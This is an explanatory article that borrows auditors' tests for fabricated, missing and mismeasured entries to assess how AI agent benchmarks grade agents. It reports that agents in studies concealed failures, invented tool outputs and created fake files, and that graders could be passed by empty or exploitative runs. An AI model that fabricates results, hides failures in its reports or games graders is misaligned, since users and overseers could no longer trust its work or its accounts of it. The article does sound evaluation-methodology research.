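# Separating Fabrication, Omission and Mismeasurement Errors in Evaluations of Autonomous Agents

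## What are existence, completeness and valuation errors in an agent's work?

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools, such as a web browser or an accounting package, and usually ends by reporting what it did. An agent evaluation sets the agent a task and checks the outcome, which can be wrong in three ways. A fabrication is something in the outcome that has no basis. An omission is something missing that belongs there. A mismeasurement is the right thing with the wrong amount, label, severity or origin. Financial auditors make the same division, using the terms existence, completeness and valuation, and they test the three separately because a procedure that reliably finds invented entries may be unable to find missing ones.

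Paying supplier invoices illustrates the difference well, and benchmarks already include this task. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test suite for general-purpose agents, one task gives the agent six supplier invoices to match line by line against purchase orders (what the firm ordered) and goods receipts (what arrived). The agent must post only the invoices that match fully and report every discrepancy. Work of this sort is still hard for agents. In *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), the best of nine models scored 56.4% on 160 tasks in reconciling accounts, posting transactions and producing reports, graded using rubrics written by accountants.

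Suppose a firm receives 40 supplier invoices in March. It asks an agent to pay every invoice that agrees with its purchase order and goods receipt, to hold the others, and to report on both groups. Thirty-six invoices agree and four do not. The agent correctly holds the four and makes 35 payments. One payment is for an invoice that the firm had already paid in February, so the March request did not call for it (a fabrication). The agent does not pay two of the 36 matching invoices (two omissions). It also pays £5,400 on an invoice for £4,500 (a mismeasurement).

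A reviewer who looks for the March invoice behind each of the 35 payments will find the repeated payment. If she also compares amounts, she will find the £900 overpayment. But however careful she is, she can still miss the two unpaid invoices, because she is only looking at payments. To find them, she has to start from the invoices and check whether each was paid.

### What auditors mean by an assertion

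When a company publishes accounts, it makes several claims with each figure. A company that reports "trade payables, £120,000" implies that it owes these debts, that it owes no others of the kind, and that £120,000 is the right amount. Auditors call such claims assertions. The IAASB, which sets international auditing standards, published the current version of its standard on the subject, ISA 315, in December 2019. The British edition, *ISA (UK) 315 (Revised July 2020)* (2025), published by the UK regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), defines assertions as representations, "explicit or otherwise", about how the accounts recognise, measure, present and disclose information. It has auditors use them to consider the kinds of misstatement that could occur.

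The standard has one set of assertions for the events of a period, such as sales, and another for balances at the period's end, such as debts. For events, occurrence takes the place of existence and means that the recorded transactions "have occurred, and such transactions and events pertain to the entity". Completeness means that "all transactions and events that should have been recorded have been recorded". Accuracy concerns the amounts and other data for the events the company recorded. For balances, the corresponding assertions are existence, completeness, and "accuracy, valuation and allocation". In the US, the PCAOB oversees the audits of public companies. Its standard, *AS 1105*, merges the two sets into five categories, including existence or occurrence, completeness, and valuation or allocation. The international standard also includes cut-off (the right period) and classification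 (the right account), which both fit under mismeasurement when applied to an agent's work.

The FRC lets auditors express the assertions differently as long as they cover every aspect, and the PCAOB allows other assertions if they suffice to identify the potential misstatements. The scheme can therefore be cut to three for agents, provided nothing important is lost. The requirement that a transaction "pertain to the entity" might be lost. A genuine purchase by a sister company fails the occurrence assertion if it is recorded in the wrong firm's books. This matters below because an agent's unrequested actions are also real.

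The definition of completeness, unlike that of occurrence, uses the word "should". An auditor needs the evidence for a recorded sale to check that it happened, but needs some independent idea of what should be in the sales ledger to check that the ledger is complete.

Evidence for one assertion does not establish the others either. The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 500* (2025), which deals with audit evidence, uses inventory as an example: evidence that the goods exist is no substitute for evidence of their value.

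### Vouching and tracing

The procedures for testing existence and completeness use mostly the same documents but work through them in opposite directions. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, describes both in its guidance for exam candidates, using sales as the example.

To test whether sales occurred, the auditor samples entries from the sales account in the ledger. For each entry, she looks for the sales invoice, the shipping record and the customer's order. An entry without these documents may be fictitious. This procedure, called vouching, starts from the record and looks for support in the source documents.

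To test completeness, she picks a sample of customer orders instead. She follows each one forward to the dispatch note, then to the invoice, then to the ledger. If the goods left the building and the ledger shows no sale, she has found an omission. This is tracing: it starts from the source and looks for a counterpart in the record. (Auditors are loose with these verbs, and the ACCA guidance itself uses "trace" for a test that begins at the ledger. The starting point is what counts.)

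A sample drawn from a ledger cannot include an entry that is missing from it, even if the sample is the whole ledger, so neither more effort nor a larger sample will find the omission. The FRC's evidence standard gives the example of accounts payable, the money a company owes its suppliers. An auditor who suspects that the figure is too high can usefully test the recorded payables. If she suspects that it is too low, testing the recorded payables "would not be relevant", and the relevant evidence is instead in later payments, unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements and receiving reports with no matching invoice. Laudato, a technical adviser at ACCA, repeats the example and says explicitly that the understatement test is the one for completeness.

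One of ACCA's practice questions shows how easily people confuse existence with completeness. It asks which procedure tests the completeness of a company's fixed assets. The correct option is to read through the repairs account for items that are really new equipment, because an item missing from one record may be misclassified in another. A tempting wrong option is to select assets from the register and inspect them, which tests existence. Selecting machines on the factory floor and looking them up in the register would also have tested completeness.

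Tracing can reveal an omission only if the missing item appears in the source it starts from. If the person who left a debt out of the ledger also keeps the file of unpaid bills, the debt may be missing from both. Suppliers' statements help because the supplier writes them and has a strong motive to list what it is still owed. ACCA describes reconciling payables to suppliers' statements as mainly a completeness test that also gives some assurance about existence. The PCAOB's general rule is that evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it.

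Checking for valuation errors requires different work, such as recalculating an invoice or comparing an asset's recorded cost with the purchase document. An evaluator can check whether two amounts agree only if the item in the record has a counterpart in the source.

### Why auditors can test each account in one direction

Auditors test assets mainly for overstatement and liabilities mainly for understatement, a practice called directional testing. They do this partly because a company may have a motive to misstate its accounts in a particular direction. The FRC gives the example of a company that will show its accounts to lenders, which has reason to overstate its assets and revenue and to understate its liabilities and expenses.

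The other part is double-entry bookkeeping, which records each transaction as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another. Assets and expenses normally have debit balances, while liabilities and income have credit balances. Buying £4,500 of timber on credit adds £4,500 to both expenses and payables. *Audit Procedures (IAP)*, a note by Collings for accountancy students, therefore states the rule as testing debits for overstatement and credits for understatement.

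This rule has auditors test income for understatement because it is a credit, although a company seeking a loan would overstate it. Auditors can still catch the overstatement through a linked account. A fictitious sale on credit inflates both income and receivables (what customers owe), and auditors test receivables for overstatement because they are an asset. Likewise, hiding a supplier's bill lowers both expenses and payables, and testing payables for understatement can catch it.

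In general, testing debit balances only for overstatement and credit balances only for understatement covers both kinds of error on both sides. The error in each balance is the recorded figure minus the true one. The true accounts balance and so do the recorded ones, so the debit errors and the credit errors must have the same total. If testing establishes that no debit balance is too high and no credit balance is too low, the debit errors add up to zero or less and the credit errors to zero or more. Since the totals are equal, both must be zero. And because no debit error is positive and no credit error is negative, each individual error must be zero too.

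Real audits only approximate this, since they rely on samples and tolerate small errors. Auditors also differ in how much they use the shortcut. Laudato treats it as optional. In a thread called *Directional testing* on the accountancy-training site OpenTuition, a tutor observed that people seem to discuss it less than they used to.

An agent's report has no such link. It is a list of claims, and a false claim on one line need not affect any other line. If the agent deletes a payment from its report, the remaining lines look the same. An evaluator who has vouched every line therefore knows a lot about fabrication but almost nothing about omission, and has to run the other test as well.

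Totals in a report can serve as a check, but only up to a point, because a payment that shouldn't have been made can offset an invoice that was missed. If the agent in the March example reports 40 invoices received, 35 paid and 4 held, the last two figures add up to only 39, so something is wrong. Two good invoices went unpaid, but the gap is only one because the repeated February payment is counted among the 35. If the agent had made two such payments, the totals would have matched.

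### The task check and the report check

In an audit of accounts, the record is a set of books and the source is the evidence of what the company did. An agent's work needs two comparisons. The task check compares what the agent did with what the user asked for. The record is the state the agent left behind (the payments, edited files and sent emails), and the source is the request and any rules that came with it. The report check compares what the agent says it did or found with what happened. The record is the agent's report, and the source is the transcript of the run or, better, independent evidence such as the bank's log. Either check can reveal all three kinds of error.

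| | Fabrication (existence) | Omission (completeness) | Mismeasurement (valuation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task check: what the agent did, against what the firm asked for | Pays an invoice that the firm had already settled, which nobody requested | Leaves a matching invoice unpaid | Pays £5,400 on an invoice for £4,500 |
| Report check: what the agent says, against what happened | Lists a payment that never went out | Leaves out a payment that the bank rejected | Attributes a held invoice to a wrong price when the real fault was a short delivery |

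The top left cell treats an unrequested payment as an existence error, even though the money has been paid, because existence is always relative to a source. In the task check, the source is the request, and nothing in it supports the payment. Similarly, nothing in a company's own dealings supports a sister company's purchase recorded in its books by mistake. A second task in *AGIBenchmark* tests for the same error. The agent must decide on five pending expense reports under a travel policy, but the queue also holds a report that the firm has already reimbursed and that the agent must not touch. The agent could also make a completeness error by failing to decide on a pending report, or a valuation error by approving the wrong amount. The valuation error is easier to make because the nightly hotel limit rises from 140 to 150 while the agent is working.

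The two checks can give opposite results for the same event. If the agent leaves an invoice unpaid but reports it as paid, the task check shows an omission and the report check shows a fabrication. If it pays a supplier nobody mentioned and doesn't report the payment, the task check shows a fabrication and the report check shows an omission. An agent that pays the wrong invoice and says so has failed the task but reported honestly, and an evaluator presumably wants to know both.

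An error's label also depends on which list the evaluator is testing. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build working agents, includes a task in which the agent flags suspect supplier invoices for a human to review. If the agent fails to flag a faulty invoice, that invoice is an omission from the list of flags. If the firm then paid it, the same invoice would be an unsupported entry in the list of payments. So the labels mean little until the evaluator has specified which record to test and which source to check it against.

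The source for the report check needs to be chosen carefully, because the transcript of a run is partly the agent's own account. In the *AGIBenchmark* invoice task, the first posting returns only "submitted", and the agent has to look at the ledger to learn what happened to it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) takes the distinction between occurrence and completeness directly from ISA 315 and applies it to agents' logs. Signatures and tamper-proofing protect the entries a log already has, but "No field reveals an event that was never written". According to the paper, a claim that a log captures every external action therefore requires reconciling the log in both directions with a record that the agent does not write and that every such action must reach. For email, that record could be the mail gateway's log.

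### Counting the errors, and weighing them

For either check, let R be the set of items in the record and T the set of items that should be there. Write R ∖ T for the items in R that are not in T, R ∩ T for the items in both, and put bars around a set to count its members. Then:

- fabrication rate = |R ∖ T| / |R|
- omission rate = |T ∖ R| / |T|
- value error = the disagreement in amount, label, severity or origin over the items in R ∩ T

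In the task check of the March example, R has 35 payments, T has 36, and 34 are in both. The fabrication rate is 1/35, or 2.9%, and the omission rate is 2/36, or 5.6%. One of the 34 shared payments has a wrong amount, so the value error is 1/34 by count or £900 by amount, depending on what the reader needs. In terms of the standard machine learning measures, precision is one minus the fabrication rate and recall is one minus the omission rate, as long as a recorded item counts as right whenever it has a counterpart in T.

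That last condition requires the evaluator to choose a matching rule. The figures above come from matching payments to invoices by invoice number alone. If the amounts must also agree, the £5,400 payment no longer matches any invoice. It becomes a fabrication and the £4,500 invoice becomes an omission, so the fabrication rate rises to 2/35 and the omission rate to 3/36. The stricter rule replaces one mismeasurement with two errors of other kinds, even though the agent's work is the same.

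The sets also differ between the two checks. The payments the agent made are R in the task check, but in the report check they belong to T, along with failures and findings the user would need to know about. A transcript may hold hundreds of trivial steps that no sensible report would mention, so someone has to judge what belongs in T.

Auditors make such judgements using the concept of materiality. An error is material if it would change a decision that someone makes based on the record. The FRC notes that a misstatement can be material because of its nature or circumstances as well as its size. A £50 payment to an account nobody recognises may deserve more attention than a £900 overpayment to a regular supplier, who will probably return the money. The rates above give all these errors the same weight.

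*Priced, not passed* (Theodoro and Theodoro, 2026) instead puts a price on each error. It has agents audit synthetic Brazilian companies with defects planted in their books and tax filings. Each false finding costs 250 reais for the hours spent investigating it, and a missed defect costs whatever the law would charge. For defects that require judgement, such as personal spending booked as a business expense, the price is 1.75 times the amount involved, multiplied by the probability that the tax authority acts. Missing 40,000 reais of personal spending therefore costs 10,500 reais at a probability of 0.15, as much as 42 false findings. At 0.05 it costs as much as 14, and at 0.40 as much as 112. How heavily an omission counts relative to a fabrication thus depends greatly on a probability that the evaluator has to assume.

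One of the agents in that study, built on a Gemini model, made no false findings in 90 runs, so vouching its findings would have given it a perfect score. But it found only 57.8% of the planted defects, and its whole loss, about 12,000 reais a run, came from the defects it missed. The 57.8% figure is probably inflated, because in this first round of runs the agents could open a file that described the kinds of defect, and they read it in most of the runs that the researchers examined.

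## Do agent evaluations tell the three errors apart?

Agent evaluations mostly do not tell the three errors apart. A typical benchmark marks each run as a pass or a fail and gives each agent a single score, so agents that make quite different mistakes can get the same score. Some scoring programs also miss particular kinds of error. Published lists of agents' errors are more detailed, but they often sort errors by the stage of work at which they arose, which does not separate omissions from fabrications because either can arise at any stage.

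### How a single score merges the errors

Suppose a firm's invoices contain 100 discrepancies and three agents each try to list them. Agent A reports 80 of them and nothing else. Agent B reports all 100, plus 25 that it invented. Agent C reports all 100 and invents none, but gives the wrong amount for 11.

Evaluators often score lists like these with F1, which combines precision (the share of reported items that are right) and recall (the share of true items that the agent reported):

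F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Agent | Items reported | Items right | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which omits 20 | 80 | 80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| B, which invents 25 | 125 | 100 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| C, which gets 11 amounts wrong | 100 | 89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

If h is the number of correct items, f the number of fabrications and o the number of omissions, precision is h/(h + f), recall is h/(h + o), and F1 simplifies to 2h/(2h + f + o). F1 depends on f and o only through their sum, so swapping a fabrication for an omission leaves the score unchanged.

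The formula has no term for mismeasurements. Agent C scores 0.89 under exact matching, which counts an item as right only if the amount also agrees. Each wrong amount therefore counts as both a fabrication and an omission, like the £5,400 payment in the March example. If the evaluator matches by invoice number instead, C scores 1.00 even though its report contains 11 wrong amounts.

Errors are even harder to see in a net total than in an F1 score. If a fourth agent omitted 10 of 100 discrepancies and invented 10 others, with every item worth £100, its total would still match the true total of £10,000, but its F1 would fall to 0.90.

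Real scoring programs have weaknesses of this kind. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) audited the graders of several benchmarks by giving them work known to be right or wrong. In *Agents' Last Exam*, which has a separate scoring program for each task, one program compares five aggregate counts of processed transactions and gives full marks even if the agent assigns every transaction to "unknown customer". Another scores a list of genes by computing precision over the true genes only, so an agent can add any number of false ones without losing marks.

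### Three ways of grading what an agent did

Most benchmarks that give agents tools focus on what the agent did (the task check) rather than what it said (the report check), but they differ in how much of the task check they cover. The table shows what three well-known designs can detect when they work as intended.

| Design | Fabrication: an unrequested action | Omission: a missing action | Mismeasurement: a wrong value | The report check |
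|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench: compare the final database with an expected one | Yes | Yes | Yes | On some tasks, a missing or wrong required fact, but not an invented one |
| AppWorld: test for the requested changes and for side effects | If a test covers it | Yes | Yes | Only the answer, if the task calls for one |
| SWE-bench Verified: run software tests | Only if it breaks a test | If a test covers it | If a test covers it | No |

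**τ-bench.** In this benchmark, an agent handles customer service requests from a language model that plays the customer. The agent uses tools to change bookings or orders in a simulated company's database. In the original version, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a program compares the database at the end of the conversation with an annotated goal state. The current version, Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, still measures success by the database updates, including in a new banking domain. It has 375 tasks, according to the page for Harbor's *tau3-bench*, a packaged copy of the benchmark.

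An extra refund, a forgotten refund and a refund of the wrong amount all leave the database in the wrong state, so this method can detect all three errors in the task check. But it reports each of them only as a "fail". A row-by-row comparison would also show which rows were extra, missing or altered.

The rules also vary by domain. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) details them for the 278 airline, retail and telecom tasks. Airline tasks combine the database comparison with a search of the agent's messages for required information. In retail, the current version uses a language model to judge statements about the conversation, but only 40 of the 114 tasks have such statements. Telecom tasks test specific conditions in the final state, so a harmful change that no condition covers would presumably pass.

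An agent that does nothing can pass some of these tasks. When a customer wants something that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, the correct final database is the same as the initial one. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that a trivial agent returning only empty responses passed 38% of the original airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. The trivial agent never told customers that they couldn't have what they wanted, but checking the database can't detect that omission.

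The flaw remains after several rounds of repairs. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues audited 146 airline and banking tasks and found 24, all in the airline domain, where an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison. On 23 of them, the agent also gets full marks. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, reports that a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, ended 75 of 150 airline trials with an empty response but still scored 93.3. It concludes that τ-bench inflates the scores of such models.

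In the same audit, the researchers tested for subtler errors by taking each task's reference solution and either removing one step (an omission) or changing one value to a neighbouring one (a mismeasurement). On 89 of the 146 tasks, the official grader caught every altered version. On 33 others, it rejected an agent that took no action, yet it caught only 53% of the altered versions on average. The researchers also added harmless steps, such as an extra database query, to check that the grader still accepted the solution. They did not measure how reliably it catches harmful additions.

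Sometimes the answer key is wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a customer who cancels two reservations and wants to know the total cost of the remaining flights. The agent made all five expected tool calls, left the database in the right state and correctly answered $708. The grader failed the agent because the expected answer was "1628", which included the cancelled reservations. Anyone reading the result would think the agent had got an amount wrong. According to the page *τ-bench (airline, original)* on Princeton's agent leaderboard, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known grading or specification problems. Sierra has since corrected expected actions and removed ambiguities, drawing on outside audits.

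**AppWorld.** Agents in AppWorld operate simulated everyday apps, such as one for payments, and each task has its own tests of the resulting database changes. Some tests check for the changes that the user requested, while others check for changes that should not have happened, such as edits to existing records. In audit terms, the benchmark tests for both completeness and existence. It then combines the results into one verdict, and an agent completes a task only if it passes every test. The leaderboard *AppWorld Challenge* gives the share of tasks that an agent completes and the share of scenarios in which it completes every task.

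The completeness tests seem to be the stronger of the two. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, took correct runs of 48 AppWorld tasks and planted errors in them. The tests rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work, including runs in which the agent claimed success and wrote nothing. Abrich also made each correct run repeat its last action, which added a recorded change in 15 of the 48 tasks. The tests caught nine of those 15 and passed the other six.

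In three of the six tasks, the agent has to request money from each coworker who has not paid for a work dinner. A correct run sends three requests, and the altered run sends one of them twice. The tests match requests to coworkers by name, so the duplicate merges with the original and the run passes. The other three tasks involve adding songs to a queue. Adding a count of the new records to the tests fixed all six without rejecting any correct run.

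Abrich designed the errors after reading the tests, and the six tasks come from just two templates, so six in 15 is not an estimate of how often the tests miss unrequested actions. The result does show that a benchmark built to catch side effects can catch every planted omission and still miss a duplicate payment request. Test writers can tell from the request which requested changes to check for, but they have to anticipate unrequested ones unless the test compares the whole database, as τ-bench does.

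SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a reported problem in a real software project and runs the project's tests on the agent's patch. A patch that leaves out part of the fix or computes a wrong value fails if a test covers that behaviour. An unrequested change, such as removing an unrelated feature, goes unnoticed unless it breaks a test.

Zhang and colleagues ran the tests on 140 tasks and kept the 138 with stable results. An empty patch failed on all 138, and the reference patch with one line removed failed wherever the researchers could construct it. But they also cite an exploit that tampered with the environment in which the tests ran and scored 100% without solving any task.

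Incomplete patches do better on some other software benchmarks. DeepSWE uses hand-written tests meant to accept any working implementation, and the researchers considered its graders the strongest they had examined. Yet on 36 of 106 tasks, the reference patch got full marks after they removed one block of its changes. That is a large share, although some of those blocks may not have been essential, since a patch can contain documentation as well as code.

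To build SWE-bench Verified, developers screened 1,699 tasks, flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions, and drew the benchmark's 500 tasks from those that passed the screening. A later check found that the tests for 26 of the 500 still accepted wrong patches. Such corrections affect rankings, and Zhu and colleagues report that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were incorrect. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, cite evidence from OpenAI that tests still reject some working solutions, and note a shift away from the benchmark for evaluating the strongest models.

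All three designs largely neglect the report check. As *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) points out, AppWorld and several similar benchmarks grade the final state and not the agent's claim of success. This sensibly keeps a false claim from raising the score, but it also means that a false claim isn't penalized beyond the failure itself. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) makes the same criticism of tool-use benchmarks that score the final answer. When a tool fails, an agent that admits it and an agent that makes up the tool's output get the same score if both answers are wrong.

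### Taxonomies that sort errors by stage

A failure taxonomy might supply detail that a pass or fail leaves out. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) presents DEFT, the most detailed taxonomy for research agents. The team built it from about 1,000 reports that such agents had written. Five language models proposed labels for what went wrong, and human experts helped to refine these labels into 14 types of failure. The team grouped the types by stage, with 39% of failures in generation (writing the report), 33% in retrieval and 28% in reasoning.

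The paper's worked examples show that these stages match the three errors poorly, because omissions occur in every stage. One agent was asked to rank the top ten research groups in quantum networking but only described how one might do so, which DEFT classes as a reasoning failure. Another cited mostly papers from 2015 or earlier in a review that needed recent research, a retrieval failure. A third left out the feature table, benchmark data and user interviews that the user had requested, which DEFT classes as a generation failure.

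Fabrications are just as scattered across categories. One agent couldn't access the databases it needed, so it kept to its outline and filled the chapters with material it made up (reasoning). Another cited database entries that don't exist (retrieval). A third gave a private investor's family fund an "audited" annual return of 30.2%, a figure it apparently invented (generation).

Re-sorting the 14 types by their definitions gives the following.

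| Error | DEFT types | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Strategic content fabrication | 19.0% |
| Omission | Lack of analytical depth; limited analytical scope | 12.0% |
| Mismeasurement | Information representation misalignment, such as treating a weak source as an authority | 2.9% |
| Could be more than one | Insufficient external information acquisition; content specification deviation; failure to understand requirements; verification mechanism failure; deficient analytical rigor; information integration failure; information handling deficiency | 55.8% |
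| None of the three | Rigid planning; redundant content; poor structure | 10.4% |

For over half of the failures, the assigned type does not show which error the agent made. The largest of these types, insufficient external information acquisition, accounts for 16.3% of failures and is defined to include both incomplete coverage and claims without empirical grounding. Omissions make up 28% of failures and outnumber fabrications if this whole type counts as omission, but make up 12% and fall behind fabrications if none of it does. DEFT therefore cannot show whether omission or fabrication is more common in research reports, although the paper singles out fabrication as the leading problem.

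Sorting errors by stage still helps a developer decide whether to fix the search step or the writing step. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which has agents rediscover scientific findings, also sorts errors this way, using stages from planning to conclusions. But a taxonomy can record both where a failure began and what kind of error resulted. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) gives each failure one code for its mechanism, such as never finding the right file, and another for its symptom. The symptoms include "factually incorrect" and "incomplete or shallow", so a reader can count wrong statements and omissions separately, whatever their cause.

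ToolFailBench, by Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, looks closer to the audit scheme. It has 750 questions that need a tool and 250 that don't. The tools return values chosen to contradict what a model probably remembers, such as an unexpected share price, so that the answer reveals whether the model used the tool's value. A rule-based program and two language models label each response, and the majority decides. A response to a question that needs a tool can be correct or fall into one of three classes:

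- Tool-Skip: the model made no valid tool call.
- Result-Ignore: it called the tool but did not use the result.
- Output-Fabrication: it called the tool and added invented details.

On the other 250 questions, a needless call counts as Unnecessary-Tool-Use.

Output-Fabrication corresponds to fabrication in the report check, and Unnecessary-Tool-Use to an unrequested action in the task check. The other two labels each mix different errors. Result-Ignore covers both answers that give a remembered price instead of the tool's price (a mismeasurement) and empty or generic answers (an omission). Tool-Skip is an omission in the task check, since a necessary call is missing, but it applies whether the model refuses to answer or invents an answer.

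Across the 19 models in the main comparison, Tool-Skip rates run from 12% to 29%, while Output-Fabrication never exceeds 2.5%. The low fabrication rate doesn't show that models rarely make things up, because it covers only inventions that followed a real tool call. Each response gets only one label, and a response without a tool call cannot count as Output-Fabrication. Soni describes two further models that made no valid calls and in several cases wrote answers beginning "Per", followed by the name of a tool and a plausible figure. Those answers are fabrications, but the benchmark labels them Tool-Skip.

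Even so, the separate labels show differences that an overall score would hide. Qwen2.5-7B used tools properly on 65% of questions that needed them, and Llama-3.1-70B on 63%. On questions that needed no tool, Qwen never called one, while Llama called one on 78% of them.

### When a single score is enough

Benchmark designers still have good reasons to publish a single number. They need one to rank agents, unless some agent is best on every measure. A pass or fail based on the final state is also easy to compute and repeat. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) chose τ-bench partly because comparing databases gives an unambiguous result without subjective judgement. Sorting errors into types requires some of that judgement, as the DEFT categories show.

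Some useful statistics also depend on a pass-or-fail verdict. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k attempts. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, had a pass^8 below 25% on retail tasks, so it usually failed at least once in eight attempts. A company deploying an agent would want to know this regardless of which kinds of error caused the failures.

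The case for a single verdict is strongest when only a complete, correct result is useful to the user. If a patch must fix a bug, a partial fix and a wrong fix may be equally useless, so one verdict can cover both. But the grader must detect every kind of error that would spoil the result. A pass on AppWorld's dinner task means less than it appears to, because the coworker who received two payment requests would not consider the task done correctly.

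For tasks with many items, F1 ranks two agents safely if one of them is at least as good on both precision and recall and better on one. Otherwise the order depends on how much each error matters, and F1 gives equal weight to fabrications and omissions. F2, a weighted version that treats recall as twice as important as precision, gives agent B 0.95 and agent A 0.83, although their F1 scores are equal. F0.5 favours precision and swaps those two scores. An evaluator who knows the relative importance of the errors can build it into a single score, as Theodoro and Theodoro did with their prices for false and missed findings.

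A failing score is a poor guide to what needs fixing, and sometimes the agent is not at fault. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) used two language models to review the full records of 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures, separating real agent failures from grading errors and broken tasks. Because the audit sampled only failures, it could find runs that the benchmarks had wrongly failed, but not runs that they had wrongly passed.

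## How are invented claims and unrequested actions tested?

Evaluators test for invented claims by tracing the claims in an agent's report back to evidence, and for unrequested actions by comparing what the agent did with what the task called for. Error rates vary widely in both kinds of experiment. Agents falsely reported success in 0.1% of runs in one study and in most runs in another. The difference depends largely on what the researchers counted and whether they had sabotaged the task.

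### Checking a report claim by claim

To vouch a report, the evaluator splits it into single claims, looks for the tool call or file that should support each one, and decides whether it does. Suppose the agent in the March example writes, "I paid 35 invoices and held Hartley's because its price was wrong." That sentence contains three claims: that the agent made 35 payments, that it held Hartley's invoice, and that the price on the invoice differs from the one on the purchase order. The evaluator would count the payments in the bank's log, check that none went to Hartley, and compare the two prices. If the prices agree and the real fault was a short delivery, only the third claim is false. An evaluator who graded the sentence as a whole could only call it partly true.

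The method predates most agent benchmarks. Min and colleagues introduced it in *FActScore* (2023) to check long texts written by language models. They split each text into "atomic facts", short statements that contain one piece of information each, and then calculated:

FActScore = atomic facts that the knowledge source supports / all atomic facts in the text

The score is an average over the prompts that the model answered. It measures only precision, and it counts both a wrong date and an invented event as unsupported, so it does not distinguish mismeasurements from fabrications.

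*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, lists the assumptions behind the score: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. An agent's run can easily break the last assumption, since an invoice may be unpaid at step 5 and paid at step 20. The evaluator then has to decide which moment a claim refers to. Weighting all facts equally also ignores that some matter more than others.

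Models are unreliable at the final step, the verdict. In *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026), an agent judged 2,335 claim-evidence pairs from three fact-checking datasets. It correctly identified the relation between claim and evidence in 67.6% of pairs, compared with 38.3% for the best method without an agent. It flagged 89% of the claims that the evidence contradicted, did not support or only partly supported (1,270 of 1,435), but it also wrongly flagged 33% of the supported claims (295 of 900).

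Most of the claims there were bad. If only five of the 100 claims in a report were bad, the same rates would produce about four correct flags and 31 false alarms, and a person would have to check them all. Claims about an agent's actions may be easier to judge than claims about climate science, because a payment, for example, can be checked against the bank's log.

### Linking claims to evidence in a long run

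Finding evidence can also take a long time, because the support for one claim may be scattered over hundreds of tool calls. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a system that organises a coding agent's session so that a reviewer can start from a claim and work back to the evidence.

LEDGER has three layers. A program first copies the messages, tool calls and results from the session transcript into Trace Records, without interpreting them. A language model then groups these into Evidence Nodes, such as a command together with its output, and groups the Evidence Nodes into Workflow Nodes, which represent phases such as inspecting the data or stating a conclusion. Files, plots and patches have their own nodes. The model also links the nodes with labels such as "produces", between a command and a table, and "supports", between the table and a claim. The reviewer follows the links from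 the claim back to the table and then to the command, and can open the original record at each point.

In one of two case studies, an agent added a path-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library. The agent's final status listed one passing test run. The graph showed that the agent had tested the main behaviour first, then noticed that the function mishandled missing nodes, fixed it, and ran a separate test of the fix. A reviewer could therefore see which test supported which part of the function.

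A model draws the links, so a link labeled "supports" may be wrong. Kim and colleagues keep the underlying records visible for this reason. They planted no false claims in their two sessions, so their study does not show how many fabrications a reviewer using LEDGER would catch.

### Breaking the task on purpose

An evaluator can avoid most of this work by designing tasks so that no evidence can exist. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 simple file-reading or downloading tasks, each impossible to complete honestly as requested. An LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade another model's output) then checked whether the agent admitted the problem.

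| What the researchers did | What they counted | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled the file-reading tools | Answered without reporting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| Supplied a file that lacked the answer | Answered without reporting the gap | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| Put a readable decoy beside an unreadable file | Used the decoy without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| Provided no download tool | Did not report the failed download | 72.1% | 30–97.5% |
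| | Created a fake copy of the file | 22.3% | 5–42.5% |
| Requested a file that does not exist online | Did not report that the download failed | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |
| | Created a fake copy of the file | 45.0% | 0–70% |

The judge was lenient about the fake files, counting a run as honest if the agent's answer or the file itself contained any hint that the content was synthetic.

The rates cover different errors. A fake medical record saved under the requested file name is clearly a fabrication. An answer taken from the decoy is a mismeasurement of origin, since the figures exist but come from the wrong document. Failing to mention a broken tool is strictly an omission, although the agent's answer usually implies that it read the file. The researchers could detect that omission only because they had broken the tool themselves and knew what an honest report had to include.

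Ordinary demands for a strict answer format, such as multiple choice, made the problem worse. In follow-up tests on three of the models, Guo and colleagues removed these demands, and the rate of unreported failures fell from 88–95% to 48–73%. Telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual cut the rate from 64–83% to 25–50%.

These models are from 2025, and training may already have changed how models behave. GPT-5 never concealed that the online file was missing, which the researchers attribute to measures against deception described in its system card. But it answered without reporting the problem in 62.5% of tasks where the file-reading tools were disabled.

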